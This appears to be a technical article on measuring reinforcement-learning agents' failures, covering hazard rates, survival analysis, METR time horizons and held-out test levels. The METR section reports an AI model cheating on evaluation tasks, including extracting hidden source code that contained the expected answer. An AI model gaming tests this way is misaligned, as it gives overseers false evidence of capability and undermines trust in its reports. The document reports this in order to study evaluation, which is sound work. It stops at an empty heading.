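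None of the trained agents scored above 65 percent. A planning program used to check the tests scored 86 percent on the unusual-state tests, 95 percent on the partner tests and 75 percent on the memory tests, so higher scores were possible.

These results are good evidence that validation reward can miss serious weaknesses. However, the unit tests measure success instead of reward and use unusual situations instead of ordinary games, so some of the disagreement might remain even if both measures used success rates. The test scores also aren't failure rates for ordinary play, because nobody knows how often each situation would come up.

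### Scoring cyber defenders by the damage

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared agents trained on different rewards to defend simulated computer networks against an attacker. The rewards had different scales, so the researchers couldn't rank the agents by return.

Bates and colleagues scored each step by the number of compromised computers instead of by the reward. The attacker and the defender both act at each step, so the attacker may take over a computer and the defender may restore it before the step ends. In that case, neither the reward nor the agent's observation shows the compromise. The researchers therefore counted compromised computers both during and at the end of each step, and used the larger count as the score.

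Their simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, had networks of 2 to 50 computers and episodes of 100 steps. For each setting and reward, they trained 25 agents and tested them over 1,000 episodes. The table gives averages over all network sizes for agents that could place decoys, when the attacker moved first. Each mean return is calculated with the reward used to train the agent.

| Training reward at each step | Mean return | Compromised computers |
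|---|---|---|
| +1 if none are compromised | 100.0 | 0.9 |
| +1 if none are compromised, −1 if all are | 80.0 | 0.9 |
| −1 for each compromised computer | −492.9 | 4.1 |
| −1 for each compromised computer, plus costs for the defender's actions | −657.8 | 5.7 |
| −1 if all are compromised | 0.0 | 9.3 |

The agents in the last row had a mean return that was perfect to one decimal place, yet an average of 9.3 computers were compromised, because the agents were penalized only when the attacker controlled the whole network. The agents in the first row also had a perfect return, and 0.9 was the best possible score when the attacker moved first. When the order of moves varied, scores got worse for every reward. The reward in the second row then did best, with an average of 4.5, while both rewards that penalized each compromised computer led to averages above 11.

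The results were less one-sided in the second simulator, MiniCAGE, which models a company network with 13 hosts. Agents with the simplest positive reward had an average score of 1.29, slightly better than the 1.41 for agents with the simulator's standard, more complicated reward (lower is better). In the worst 5 percent of cases, however, the simplest-reward agents did worse, averaging 3.11 compared with 2.02 for the standard agents. The attacker also disrupted the network's most important server more often against the simplest-reward agents, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03 against the standard agents.

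This complicates the paper's general conclusion that sparse rewards lead to lower-risk agents, because the standard reward did better if losing that server is the catastrophe. Bates and colleagues suggest that more tuning might help the sparse agents, and that the best way to protect the server above all else might be to sacrifice other machines, which they consider unacceptable in practice. Their score counts every computer equally, so it doesn't show which agent a company should want.

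They also don't show or claim that sparse rewards are better in general. In their simulators, each episode starts with a network that is safe or nearly safe, so an agent can earn the positive reward early. Many robots have to complete a long task before they succeed even once. *RoboReward* (2026) found that robots trained on a learned estimate of progress did nearly as well as robots trained on the true success signal, while those trained on a learned estimate of success did significantly worse. In code generation, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found that partial credit made the training reward smoother but didn't improve the final solve rate. Whether shaping helps seems to depend on the task. These studies could measure its effect because they scored the agents on something other than the shaped reward.

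### Penalising spread

Another approach is to keep the return but subtract something when it varies a lot. Flageat, Lim and Cully, in *Beyond Expected Return* (2024), give the example of a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85 percent of the time and burns the eggs the other 15 percent. A second robot always cooks a decent breakfast and has the same mean return. Most people would prefer the second, so Flageat and colleagues propose comparing agents by the lower confidence bound:

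LCB = mean return − α × spread

The user chooses α, and a larger value puts more weight on consistency. With α = 0, the result is the mean. The spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between each episode's return and the median return.

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot started each episode in a slightly different state. The learning algorithm SAC achieved a mean return of about 7,269, compared with 5,156 for a method that explicitly rewarded consistency. With α = 2,000, SAC's lower confidence bound was about 3,646, below the other method's 4,865. The MADs were only 1.70 and 0.11, so reversing the ranking required a large α. From these figures, the ranking would flip at an α of roughly 1,300, so a tester who chooses α after seeing the results can decide which method ranks higher.

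A more basic problem with the bound is that the MAD is insensitive to rare failures. Suppose every good breakfast earns 100 and every burnt one earns 0. The median return is 100, and 85 percent of episodes earn exactly that, so the MAD is 0. The unreliable robot's bound is then 85 for every α, the same as for a robot that earns 85 every day. If successful returns vary a little, the MAD mostly measures that variation and would hardly change if the failures were much worse.

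The same thing happens with agents A and B. Both have a MAD of 0, so A stays ahead by 95 to 94.05 whatever the value of α. Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because a few outliers barely affect it, but in a robustness test the outliers may be what the tester is looking for. They twice call it the mean absolute deviation, which would be affected by the failures, but their formula uses the median.

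They also suggest the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This would also be 0 for A and B, and for any other agent that fails in fewer than a quarter of episodes and earns the same reward in every success. The standard deviation responds to rare failures. It is about 21.8 for A and 9.5 for B, so B overtakes A once α exceeds about 0.08. But the standard deviation also penalises unusually good episodes, and it doesn't give the number of failures.

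No summary of test results can include failures that didn't occur during the test. Flageat and colleagues ran each policy 256 times, and an agent that fails on average once in 1,000 episodes has a 77 percent chance of getting through that many without failing.

### Which numbers to report together

A tester should report the failure rate alongside the mean return for successful episodes, failed episodes and all episodes, using the same episodes and reward for every agent.

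| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 5% | 1% |
| Mean return of successes | 100 | 95 |
| Mean return of failures | 0 | 0 |
| Mean return of all episodes | 95 | 94.05 |

If some failures are catastrophes, the tester needs to report their rate and mean return separately. If the agents learned from different rewards, the tester has to choose one evaluation reward before the test, or use a direct measure of damage, as Bates and colleagues did. A tester who adds a lower confidence bound should state α and the measure of spread.

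Episodes that crash or stop early stay in the count, as in *RoboAware* (2026), which evaluates robots on combinations of skills. *RoboAware* also separates averages over all attempts from averages over successful attempts, and marks the success-only averages as undefined if no attempt succeeded.

If there is room for only two numbers, they should be the failure rate, p, and the mean return of successes. Readers can then choose their own penalty for failure, c, and calculate (1 − p) × mean return of successes − p × c for each agent.

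## How failure rate relates to episode length

A longer episode gives an agent more chances to fail. Two testers can run the same agent on the same levels, with the same definition of failure, and report very different failure rates because one let the episodes run longer.

### From risk per step to risk per episode

Take a simulated robot that has to stay on its feet. Its hazard, h, is the probability that it falls at the next step, given that it hasn't fallen yet. It gets through one step with probability 1 − h. If the hazard is the same at every step, it gets through T steps with probability (1 − h)ᵀ, so:

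probability of failing within T steps = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

With a hazard of 0.001, the failure rate depends on the time limit as follows:

| Time limit in steps | Failure rate per episode |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The robot is the same in every row, so a failure rate per episode means nothing without the time limit.

If episodes had no step limit, the robot would last 1/h = 1,000 steps on average. The median would be about 693 steps, the value of T at which (1 − h)ᵀ reaches one half. The mean is higher because a few episodes last a very long time. By step 1,000, 63 percent of episodes have ended, so reporting only the mean time to failure can mislead readers about how long most episodes last.

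A designer can also use the formula in reverse. To keep the risk over 100 steps below 5 percent, the hazard must be below 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.0005. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot crossing a crowd of moving obstacles. If the probability of breaking the safety condition is at most β at each step, the robot stays safe for K steps with probability at least (1 − β)ᴷ.

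The simulations used a β of 0.5 and ten steps per second. With these values, the formula guarantees a survival probability of only 0.1 percent after one second, and a sharper version of the bound raises this to about 10 percent. The robot did far better than that in testing, so the evidence for its safety comes from the test results rather than the guarantee.

### Survival curves and censoring

A survival curve shows S(t), the share of episodes with no failure up to and including step t. The hazard at step t is the share of the remaining episodes that fail there:

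h(t) = 1 − S(t)/S(t − 1)

If the hazard is constant, the same proportion of the remaining episodes fails at every step. The hazard would increase over the episode for a robot whose motors overheat, and decrease for one that mostly falls while getting up from the floor.

In most tests, some episodes reach the time limit without failing. If a robot is still standing when its episode ends at step 300, the tester knows that it lasted 300 steps but not when it would have fallen, so statisticians call the observation censored.

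In a hypothetical test, a robot runs ten episodes. Five have a limit of 100 steps, and the robot stays up in all of them. The other five have a limit of 300 steps. The robot falls in three of these, at steps 40, 60 and 150, and stays up in the other two.

Dividing 3 falls by 10 episodes gives a failure rate of 30 percent, but five of those episodes ended at step 100, and the robot might have fallen later. The average time of the three falls, 83 steps, is even more misleading because it leaves out every episode in which the robot stayed up.

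The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which two statisticians introduced in 1958, counts each episode for as long as it was running. At every step with a fall, the tester works out what share of the episodes still running got through that step, then multiplies these shares together:

| Step of the fall | Episodes still running | Share that got through | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
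| 60 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.53 |

The estimated probability of falling within 300 steps is therefore 47 percent. The five short episodes are included in the risk estimate for the first 100 steps but not in later ones. Only three episodes are left after that, so the estimate in the last row is very uncertain, and the data provide no information beyond step 300.

A tester who assumes a constant hazard can estimate it more simply by dividing the number of falls by the total number of steps. The ten episodes lasted 1,350 steps altogether, so the estimated hazard is 3/1,350, or about 0.0022 per step, and the mean time to failure is 450 steps.

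Both methods assume that why an episode stopped is unrelated to how likely the agent was to fail. This holds when episodes stop at a time limit chosen in advance, but not when a human grabs the robot whenever it wobbles, because those episodes were the most likely to end in a fall.

Reaching the goal also ends an episode, but a tester shouldn't treat it as censoring when estimating a failure rate per episode. If an agent reaches the goal in 90 of 100 mazes by step 10, walks into lava in 5 at step 50, and times out in the last 5, its lava death rate is 5 percent. Only ten episodes are still running at step 50, and half of them end in lava, so treating the successes as censored gives a Kaplan–Meier estimate of 50 percent. That would be the death rate if the agent had to keep walking after reaching the goal and then did as badly as in the ten slow episodes.

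For tasks with a goal, it is better to plot both the share of all episodes that have reached the goal by step t and the share that have failed by step t. Statisticians call these cumulative incidence curves. If timeouts count as failures, they all appear at the time limit.

### How mixed levels make the hazard fall

If some levels are more dangerous than others, the hazard can fall during a test even when the agent is not becoming safer as it runs.

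If the hazard is 0.002 on half of the levels and 0 on the other half, the average hazard at the start is 0.001, the same as for the robot above. After 100 steps, 9.1 percent of episodes will have failed, compared with 9.5 percent for that robot, a difference too small for a test of ordinary size to detect.

By step 1,000, only 13.5 percent of the episodes on the dangerous levels are still running, but every episode on a safe level is. The pooled hazard is now:

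(0.5 × 0.135 × 0.002) / (0.5 × 0.135 + 0.5) ≈ 0.00024

The pooled hazard has fallen by about three quarters, although the hazard on each level is unchanged, because most episodes on dangerous levels have ended and the remaining episodes are mostly on safe ones.

This can lead testers to overestimate or underestimate the risk of failure. A tester who measures the first 100 steps and assumes a constant hazard would predict that almost every episode fails within 10,000 steps, when the true figure cannot exceed 50 percent. Counting only from step 1,000 would underestimate the risk at the start of a new episode by a factor of four. Running many episodes on each level and estimating each level's hazard separately would reveal the difference.

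### Why average episode length misleads

In a balancing task that gives one point per step, episode length equals undiscounted return, so longer episodes are better. In a maze, a long episode often means the agent is lost, while a short one may be a quick success or an early failure.

Suppose agent F reaches the goal in 20 steps on every maze. Agent G walks into lava at step 5 in half of the mazes and reaches the goal at step 35 in the rest. Both agents average 20 steps per episode. Like mean return, average length mixes successes with failures, so the tester should report it separately for each outcome.

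Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that follow a reward machine. A reward machine is a diagram of the stages of a task, and the agent moves from one stage to the next when it detects an event such as a button press. The researchers trained ten agents in each of two gridworlds with perfect event detection. They then ran each agent for 1,000 episodes of up to 500 steps, with random errors in the detected events.

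In CookieWorld, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for eating it. In SymbolWorld, the first room shows which symbol to go to. The episode ends when the agent reaches any symbol, and the reward is 1 for the right symbol and −1 for a wrong one. The noise level in the table is the probability of an error each time the agent checks for events.

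| Environment | Noise level | Success rate | Steps to success | Steps to failure | Reward on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CookieWorld | 0% | 100% | 35.8 | – | – |
| CookieWorld | 10% | 84.2% | 37.2 | 500 | 0 |
| CookieWorld | 50% | 45.2% | 45.0 | 500 | 0 |
| SymbolWorld | 0% | 100% | 18.6 | – | – |
| SymbolWorld | 10% | 99.3% | 19.1 | 19.1 | −1 |
| SymbolWorld | 50% | 92.9% | 22.4 | 22.7 | −1 |

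At the highest noise level in CookieWorld, more than half of the episodes failed, but the number of steps to success grew by only about a quarter. The average over all episodes, about 294 steps, does indicate a problem. In SymbolWorld, the average over all episodes rises only from 18.6 to 22.4 steps, and a reader couldn't tell from it that one episode in 14 ended at the wrong symbol.

The figure of 500 steps to failure in CookieWorld is the time limit. If Nodari and Cerutti had allowed 1,000 steps, the figure would have been 1,000, and some of the failed agents might have found the cookie. The figure also doesn't show when an agent lost track of its task.

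In SymbolWorld, an error at the very start can replace the instruction with a different one. Even without further errors, the agent then walks to the wrong symbol about as efficiently as it would have walked to the right one. Nodari and Cerutti point out that random noise rarely hits that moment, which partly explains the high success rates.

The results of Wang and colleagues need similar care. They trained their robot in a simulated area of 12 by 12 metres with 20 moving obstacles, then tested it with 30 obstacles, or with 20 larger ones. Their method trains the policy together with a safety layer that adjusts its commands. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, both alone and with a safety filter added afterwards, and with a controller that involves no learning.

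Their formula for trajectory time shows that it averages successful episodes only:

| Test | Method | Success | Collision | Timeout | Mean time of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 obstacles | Controller without learning | 40.4% | 59.6% | 0.0% | 6.76 s |
| 30 obstacles | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% | 5.85 s |
| 30 obstacles | Same, with safety filter | 48.2% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 6.33 s |
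| 30 obstacles | New method | 88.2% | 7.8% | 4.0% | 16.25 s |
| Larger obstacles | Controller without learning | 47.2% | 52.8% | 0.0% | 6.87 s |
| Larger obstacles | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 49.6% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 6.03 s |
| Larger obstacles | Same, with safety filter | 58.2% | 41.8% | 0.0% | 6.43 s |
| Larger obstacles | New method | 95.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 14.47 s |

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the shortest average time in both tests, but with 30 obstacles that average covers only the 42 percent of crossings that succeeded. Those were probably easier or shorter than the rest, since a longer crossing gives the robot more time to hit something. The new method completes many crossings that the others don't, and some of those may be slow, so its times are not directly comparable with theirs. Still, a difference of ten seconds is probably too large to be due only to these extra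 crossings.

The new method is also the only one with timeouts. A robot that waits for a gap in the crowd avoids collisions but sometimes runs out of time. With a limit of 15 seconds, many of the method's successes would probably have become timeouts.

With 30 obstacles, the new method almost certainly had fewer collisions per second than ordinary reinforcement learning, as well as fewer per crossing. The table doesn't include the duration of failed crossings, but the successful ones give a minimum for the total time spent moving. Per 100 crossings, the new method spent at least 88.2 × 16.25 = 1,433 seconds moving and had 7.8 collisions, so it went at least 184 seconds per collision. For ordinary reinforcement learning to match this, its failed crossings would have had to last about three minutes each on average, while its successful ones took six seconds.

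The paper's times for ordinary crowds are harder to interpret. With 20 obstacles, the new method takes 6.86 seconds in the main comparison but 14.42 seconds in a later experiment that removes parts of the method one at a time. The success rate is 97.0 percent in both, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the shorter time is right, the robot slows down a lot in a denser crowd. If the longer one is right, the robot is slow everywhere, and the paper is wrong to claim that its times are comparable with those of other methods.

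### Failures per episode, per step or per kilometre

To compare agents that work at different speeds, a tester has to choose a unit of exposure, the quantity by which the number of failures is divided. Two delivery robots show why the choice matters. Each attempts 1,000 deliveries of 100 metres and completes them all. The fast robot takes 100 steps per delivery and bumps into something 10 times in total, while the slow robot takes 400 steps per delivery and bumps into something 20 times in total.

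| | Fast robot | Slow robot |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 1,000 deliveries | 10 | 20 |
| Collisions per 100 km | 10 | 20 |
| Collisions per 100,000 steps | 10 | 5 |

The slow robot has twice as many collisions for the same work, but half as many per step. A robot that never moved might have an even lower rate per step. Someone who needs parcels delivered should compare collisions per delivery or per kilometre.

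A robot can lower its collision rate per kilometre by taking detours through empty corridors. Dividing the number of collisions by the length of the shortest route avoids this. If a robot often gives up, the tester can also report collisions per completed delivery.

Rates over time make more sense when the task lasts a fixed time, such as guarding a building for eight hours. Even then, it is better to measure failures per second than per step. If a programmer makes a robot choose an action every 0.05 seconds instead of every 0.1, the number of steps doubles and the failure rate per step halves, although the robot may behave exactly as before. Dividing by episode length also causes problems in other measures, including some estimates of regret.

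A tester who publishes the total failures, episodes, steps, seconds and distance leaves readers free to use any of these rates.

### Task length and language-model agents

Researchers have also used hazard to describe how agents built on large language models perform on tasks such as repairing a program. In these studies, the time on the horizontal axis is usually not the time the agent takes.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures these agents by their time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50 percent. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds where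 the curve crosses 50 percent.

The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, with difficulty measured by how long the task takes a person. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, since METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard per minute of human time could explain METR's early results. If a long task is a chain of subtasks and failing any one ruins the whole task, the success rate falls exponentially with length. The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a task would have a 25 percent chance of completing one twice as long.

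Ord's model predicts how much the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is about 0.32, and the 99 percent horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. The model predicts 19 minutes at 80 percent, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

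A constant hazard fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6 percent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but also that combining people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall. If T₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is:

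S(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every agent, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts the typical value for agents at about 0.6.

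The difference is large away from the middle of the curve. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour, the formula gives:

| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success rate on four-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |

METR's data record whether the agent completed each task, not when it went wrong, so this result doesn't show that an agent becomes safer as it works. The curve compares short tasks with long ones, and Hamilton points out that long tasks also tend to be harder in other ways. Even if the hazard were constant within every task, mixing easy and hard tasks would push k below 1, just as mixing safe and dangerous mazes makes the pooled hazard fall. Ord had raised this possibility in his first article.

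There is some evidence that tasks differ this much. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The Weibull curve isn't clearly better than METR's logistic curve. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve fitted better for seven language models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. But according to Ord, the Weibull curve's 99 percent horizon, the task length at which it predicts 99 percent success, is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could change it a lot.

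Human completion time may also be an uneven scale for measuring task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

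The definition of failure can matter even more than the shape of the curve. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, and found that it cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 percent horizon in three ways:

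| How cheating attempts count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so it was not a neutral compromise. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks.

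METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. Some require judgment, such as designing a new test for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

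A time horizon depends on the choice of tasks, just as a failure rate depends on the level distribution. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than forecasts based on METR's tasks imply. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted.

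## Choosing the held-out environments

A failure rate applies only to the level distribution behind it, so the choice of levels determines what question a test answers. Most test sets contain one or more of these kinds of level:

| Test levels | Example for a walking robot | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh levels from the training distribution | New random terrain from the same generator | The agent hasn't merely memorised its training levels |
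| Levels graded by difficulty | The same terrain at a quarter and at half of its full height | Performance holds up to a known difficulty |
| Parameters outside the training range | Steps higher than any in training | The agent can extrapolate, at least in that direction |
| Structured or hand-designed levels | A regular staircase, a row of trenches | The agent copes with situations the designer thought of |
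| Perturbations | Noisy sensors, a weak motor | The agent tolerates that disturbance at that strength |

Levels that an attacker finds by searching for failures show that an agent can fail, but not how often it does.

### Fresh levels from the same generator

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games that build each level from a seed. The seed can change the layout, graphics and starting positions. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard test. In easy mode, the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, and in hard mode on 500 levels for 200 million steps. The tester then draws test levels from the full distribution.

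With so few training levels, leading algorithms of the time, such as PPO, did significantly worse on the test levels than on the training levels in all 16 games. The agents that Kenton and colleagues trained on 1,000 small mazes also kept walking into lava in new mazes. These older results show why a tester should state the number of training levels.

A good score on fresh levels doesn't show that an agent can handle situations the generator rarely produces. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the Procgen games generally place objects uniformly at random among the valid positions. A difficult arrangement, such as three enemies around the only exit, therefore occurs only by chance.

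### Inside and outside the training range

Packer and colleagues made three versions of each of their six control tasks. The default version fixes every physical parameter, the random version draws each one from a range around its default, and the extreme version draws each one from just outside that range. For the two-legged HalfCheetah, the default motor power is 0.90. The random version uses 0.70 to 1.10, and the extreme version uses 0.50 to 0.70 or 1.10 to 1.30.

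They trained agents on each version, tested them on all three, and reduced the nine success rates to three numbers:

- Default is the success rate after training and testing on the default version.
- Interpolation is the success rate after training and testing on the random version.
- Extrapolation combines three cases: training on default and testing on random, training on default and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme.

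The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of the three rates, which is the cube root of their product. Rates of 80, 40 and 10 percent give a score of about 32 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 43 percent. If any rate is zero, the score is also zero.

The table shows average success rates over the six tasks for agents with simple feed-forward networks. A2C and PPO are standard learning algorithms. EPOpt is an addition meant to make agents more robust. After a warm-up, it trains them only on the worst-scoring tenth of episodes.

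| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| A2C with EPOpt | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |

Training on varied levels was enough for A2C and PPO to do fairly well on similar levels, but both did worse outside the training range. These are averages, and results varied widely between tasks. In CartPole, A2C scored 100 percent on interpolation and 94 percent on extrapolation, while in Hopper, PPO scored 86 percent on default, 40 percent on interpolation and 10 percent on extrapolation.

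The last row illustrates the warning from Kirk and colleagues that a bad agent can have a small generalisation gap. A2C with EPOpt almost never succeeds, yet it loses only 0.1 points between default and extrapolation, compared with 14.4 for plain A2C. Ranking the algorithms by smallest drop would put A2C with EPOpt first.

The extreme version moves every parameter outside its training range at once. A failure there doesn't show which parameter caused it, or whether a robot with only one weak motor would also fail. Tuning may also explain part of the drop. Packer and colleagues chose learning rates and similar settings by testing agents on the version they had trained on, which favours the default and interpolation scores.

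### Perturbing the agent's inputs, actions and surroundings

The Robust Gymnasium suite from Gu and colleagues has more than 60 tasks, including mazes, robot arms and a humanoid. To disturb what the agent observes, the software adds noise to the true state s:

observed state = s + noise

The agent chooses its action from the observed state, but the environment continues from the true state. By default, the noise comes from either a normal or a uniform distribution. The suite can also use a language model as an attacker, which receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state for the agent to act on.

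Gu and colleagues tested standard algorithms as well as ones designed for robustness, safety or multiple agents. They found that current algorithms often fell short on challenging tasks, even when only one part of the interaction was disturbed. Their suite can also corrupt the reward, but this is mainly useful for studying training, because a frozen agent that doesn't take the reward as an input will behave the same.

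The strength of a disturbance can decide which agent looks better. In this invented example, agent H is more accurate with good sensors and agent J is less sensitive to noise:

| Sensor noise | Success rate of H | Success rate of J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 85% |
| Low | 90% | 84% |
| High | 55% | 78% |

A tester who knows how noisy the real sensors are can choose the right row. Otherwise, it is better to publish all three.

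A disturbance may also leave the reward nearly unchanged. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) applied eight kinds of perturbation to 21 HalfCheetah agents. An alarm based on reward detected 44 percent of the perturbations, while their method detected 89 percent. The comparison favours their method because it raises an alarm if any of four signals is unusual, while the reward alarm uses only one. Still, reward stayed within its usual range in more than half of the trials. The agents may have coped, or the reward may not have reflected some damage, so a tester needs a direct failure criterion to tell which.

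### Fourteen curricula on five robots

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared 14 curricula (rules for choosing which levels an agent trains on) by testing each agent on several kinds of held-out terrain. They trained five agents for each combination of curriculum and simulated four-legged robot, using five robots, for 350 runs in total. Every agent learned with PPO, and agents on the same robot trained for the same number of steps. None could see the terrain ahead.

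Eight numbers describe a level. They set the slope, the height and width of stairs, the height and spacing of bumps, the width of gaps, and the height and size of blocks. A random seed fills in the details. To make an easier version of a level θ, the researchers move all eight numbers towards flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d × (θ − θ_flat)

Here d is the difficulty, from 0 to 1. At d = 0.25, a 16-degree slope becomes a 4-degree slope.

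An episode succeeds if the robot never falls and ends beyond a minimum distance from its starting point, scaled to the robot's size. The main test used 2,048 random levels at d = 0.25. Gilewicz and colleagues reused these levels at d = 0.5 and drew another 2,048 at full difficulty. They also built a held-out suite of seven terrain families: stairs up, stairs down, slopes up, slopes down, trenches, waves and blocks. Each family has four strengths with 64 levels per strength, so the suite has 1,792 levels. Every agent attempted every level eight times.

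These curricula matter most for the results:

- Domain randomisation draws levels uniformly at full difficulty. An easy version draws them at d = 0.1.
- Terrain-CL moves to harder terrain when at least half of the simulated robots succeed, and to easier terrain when they don't get far.
- SFL replays levels that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails.
- ACCEL starts with easy levels, replays those that its score marks as useful for learning, and makes small edits to them. ACCEL-grow also makes the edited levels more extreme, while ACCEL-LP favours levels on which the agent is improving.
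- PAIRED trains a level generator to find levels on which a second agent beats the first. In the PAIRED+BiBC variant, the two agents also imitate each other.

The table shows the best curriculum for each robot on random levels at d = 0.25 and on the held-out suite, with its success rate on both.

| Robot | Best on random levels | Random | Held-out | Best on held-out terrain | Random | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
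| W01-TEK | ACCEL-grow | 91.2% | 59.0% | ACCEL-grow | 91.2% | 59.0% |
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP | 64.0% | 40.4% | Terrain-CL | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Go2 | Terrain-CL | 34.1% | 27.7% | ACCEL | 27.8% | 33.4% |
| Barkour | Terrain-CL | 60.1% | 42.8% | SFL | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| Spot | PAIRED+BiBC | 17.9% | 23.2% | PAIRED+BiBC | 17.9% | 23.2% |

On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the method that scored highest on random levels did not score highest on held-out terrain. Methods with similar scores on random levels could also differ widely on held-out terrain. On Go1, easy domain randomisation scored 61.6 percent and Terrain-CL 62.3 percent on random levels, but 38.6 and 45.8 percent on held-out terrain. On Barkour, ACCEL-LP was about one point behind Terrain-CL on random levels and nearly 13 points behind on held-out terrain.

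The change of leader is less convincing on Barkour, where Terrain-CL's held-out score was not significantly below SFL's. On Go1 and Go2, the method that led on random levels did significantly worse on held-out terrain than the leader there. However, Gilewicz and colleagues could not distinguish each robot's held-out leader from the best method on random levels. Random levels were therefore useful for narrowing the choice on those two robots, but they would have ruled out SFL on Barkour.

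For each robot and test set, the researchers define a top group that contains the best method and every method that didn't score significantly lower. They didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and a method can enter the group because its runs vary a lot. On W01-TEK's random levels, PAIRED+BiBC averaged 70.3 percent and was in the top group, while easy domain randomisation averaged 90.2 percent and was not. Across 20 combinations of robot and test set, Terrain-CL was in the top group 13 times, ACCEL 11 times and ordinary domain randomisation never.

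Gilewicz and colleagues call the random levels "in-distribution", but the label is imprecise because each curriculum has its own training distribution. Levels at d = 0.25 are easier than most of those used by ordinary domain randomisation and harder than those used by its easy version. On Go1, domain randomisation succeeded on 34.9 percent of levels at d = 0.25 but only 3.9 percent at full difficulty, where it had trained. Because it rarely solved new levels of the kind it had trained on, its problem was not that it had memorised its training levels.

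Grading the levels by difficulty also reveals differences between agents that testing at a single difficulty can miss. On Barkour, easy domain randomisation scored 59.5 percent and Terrain-CL 60.1 percent at d = 0.25, but at d = 0.5 they scored 20.9 and 29.2 percent. At full difficulty, both failed at least 95 percent of the time.

### Capability envelopes

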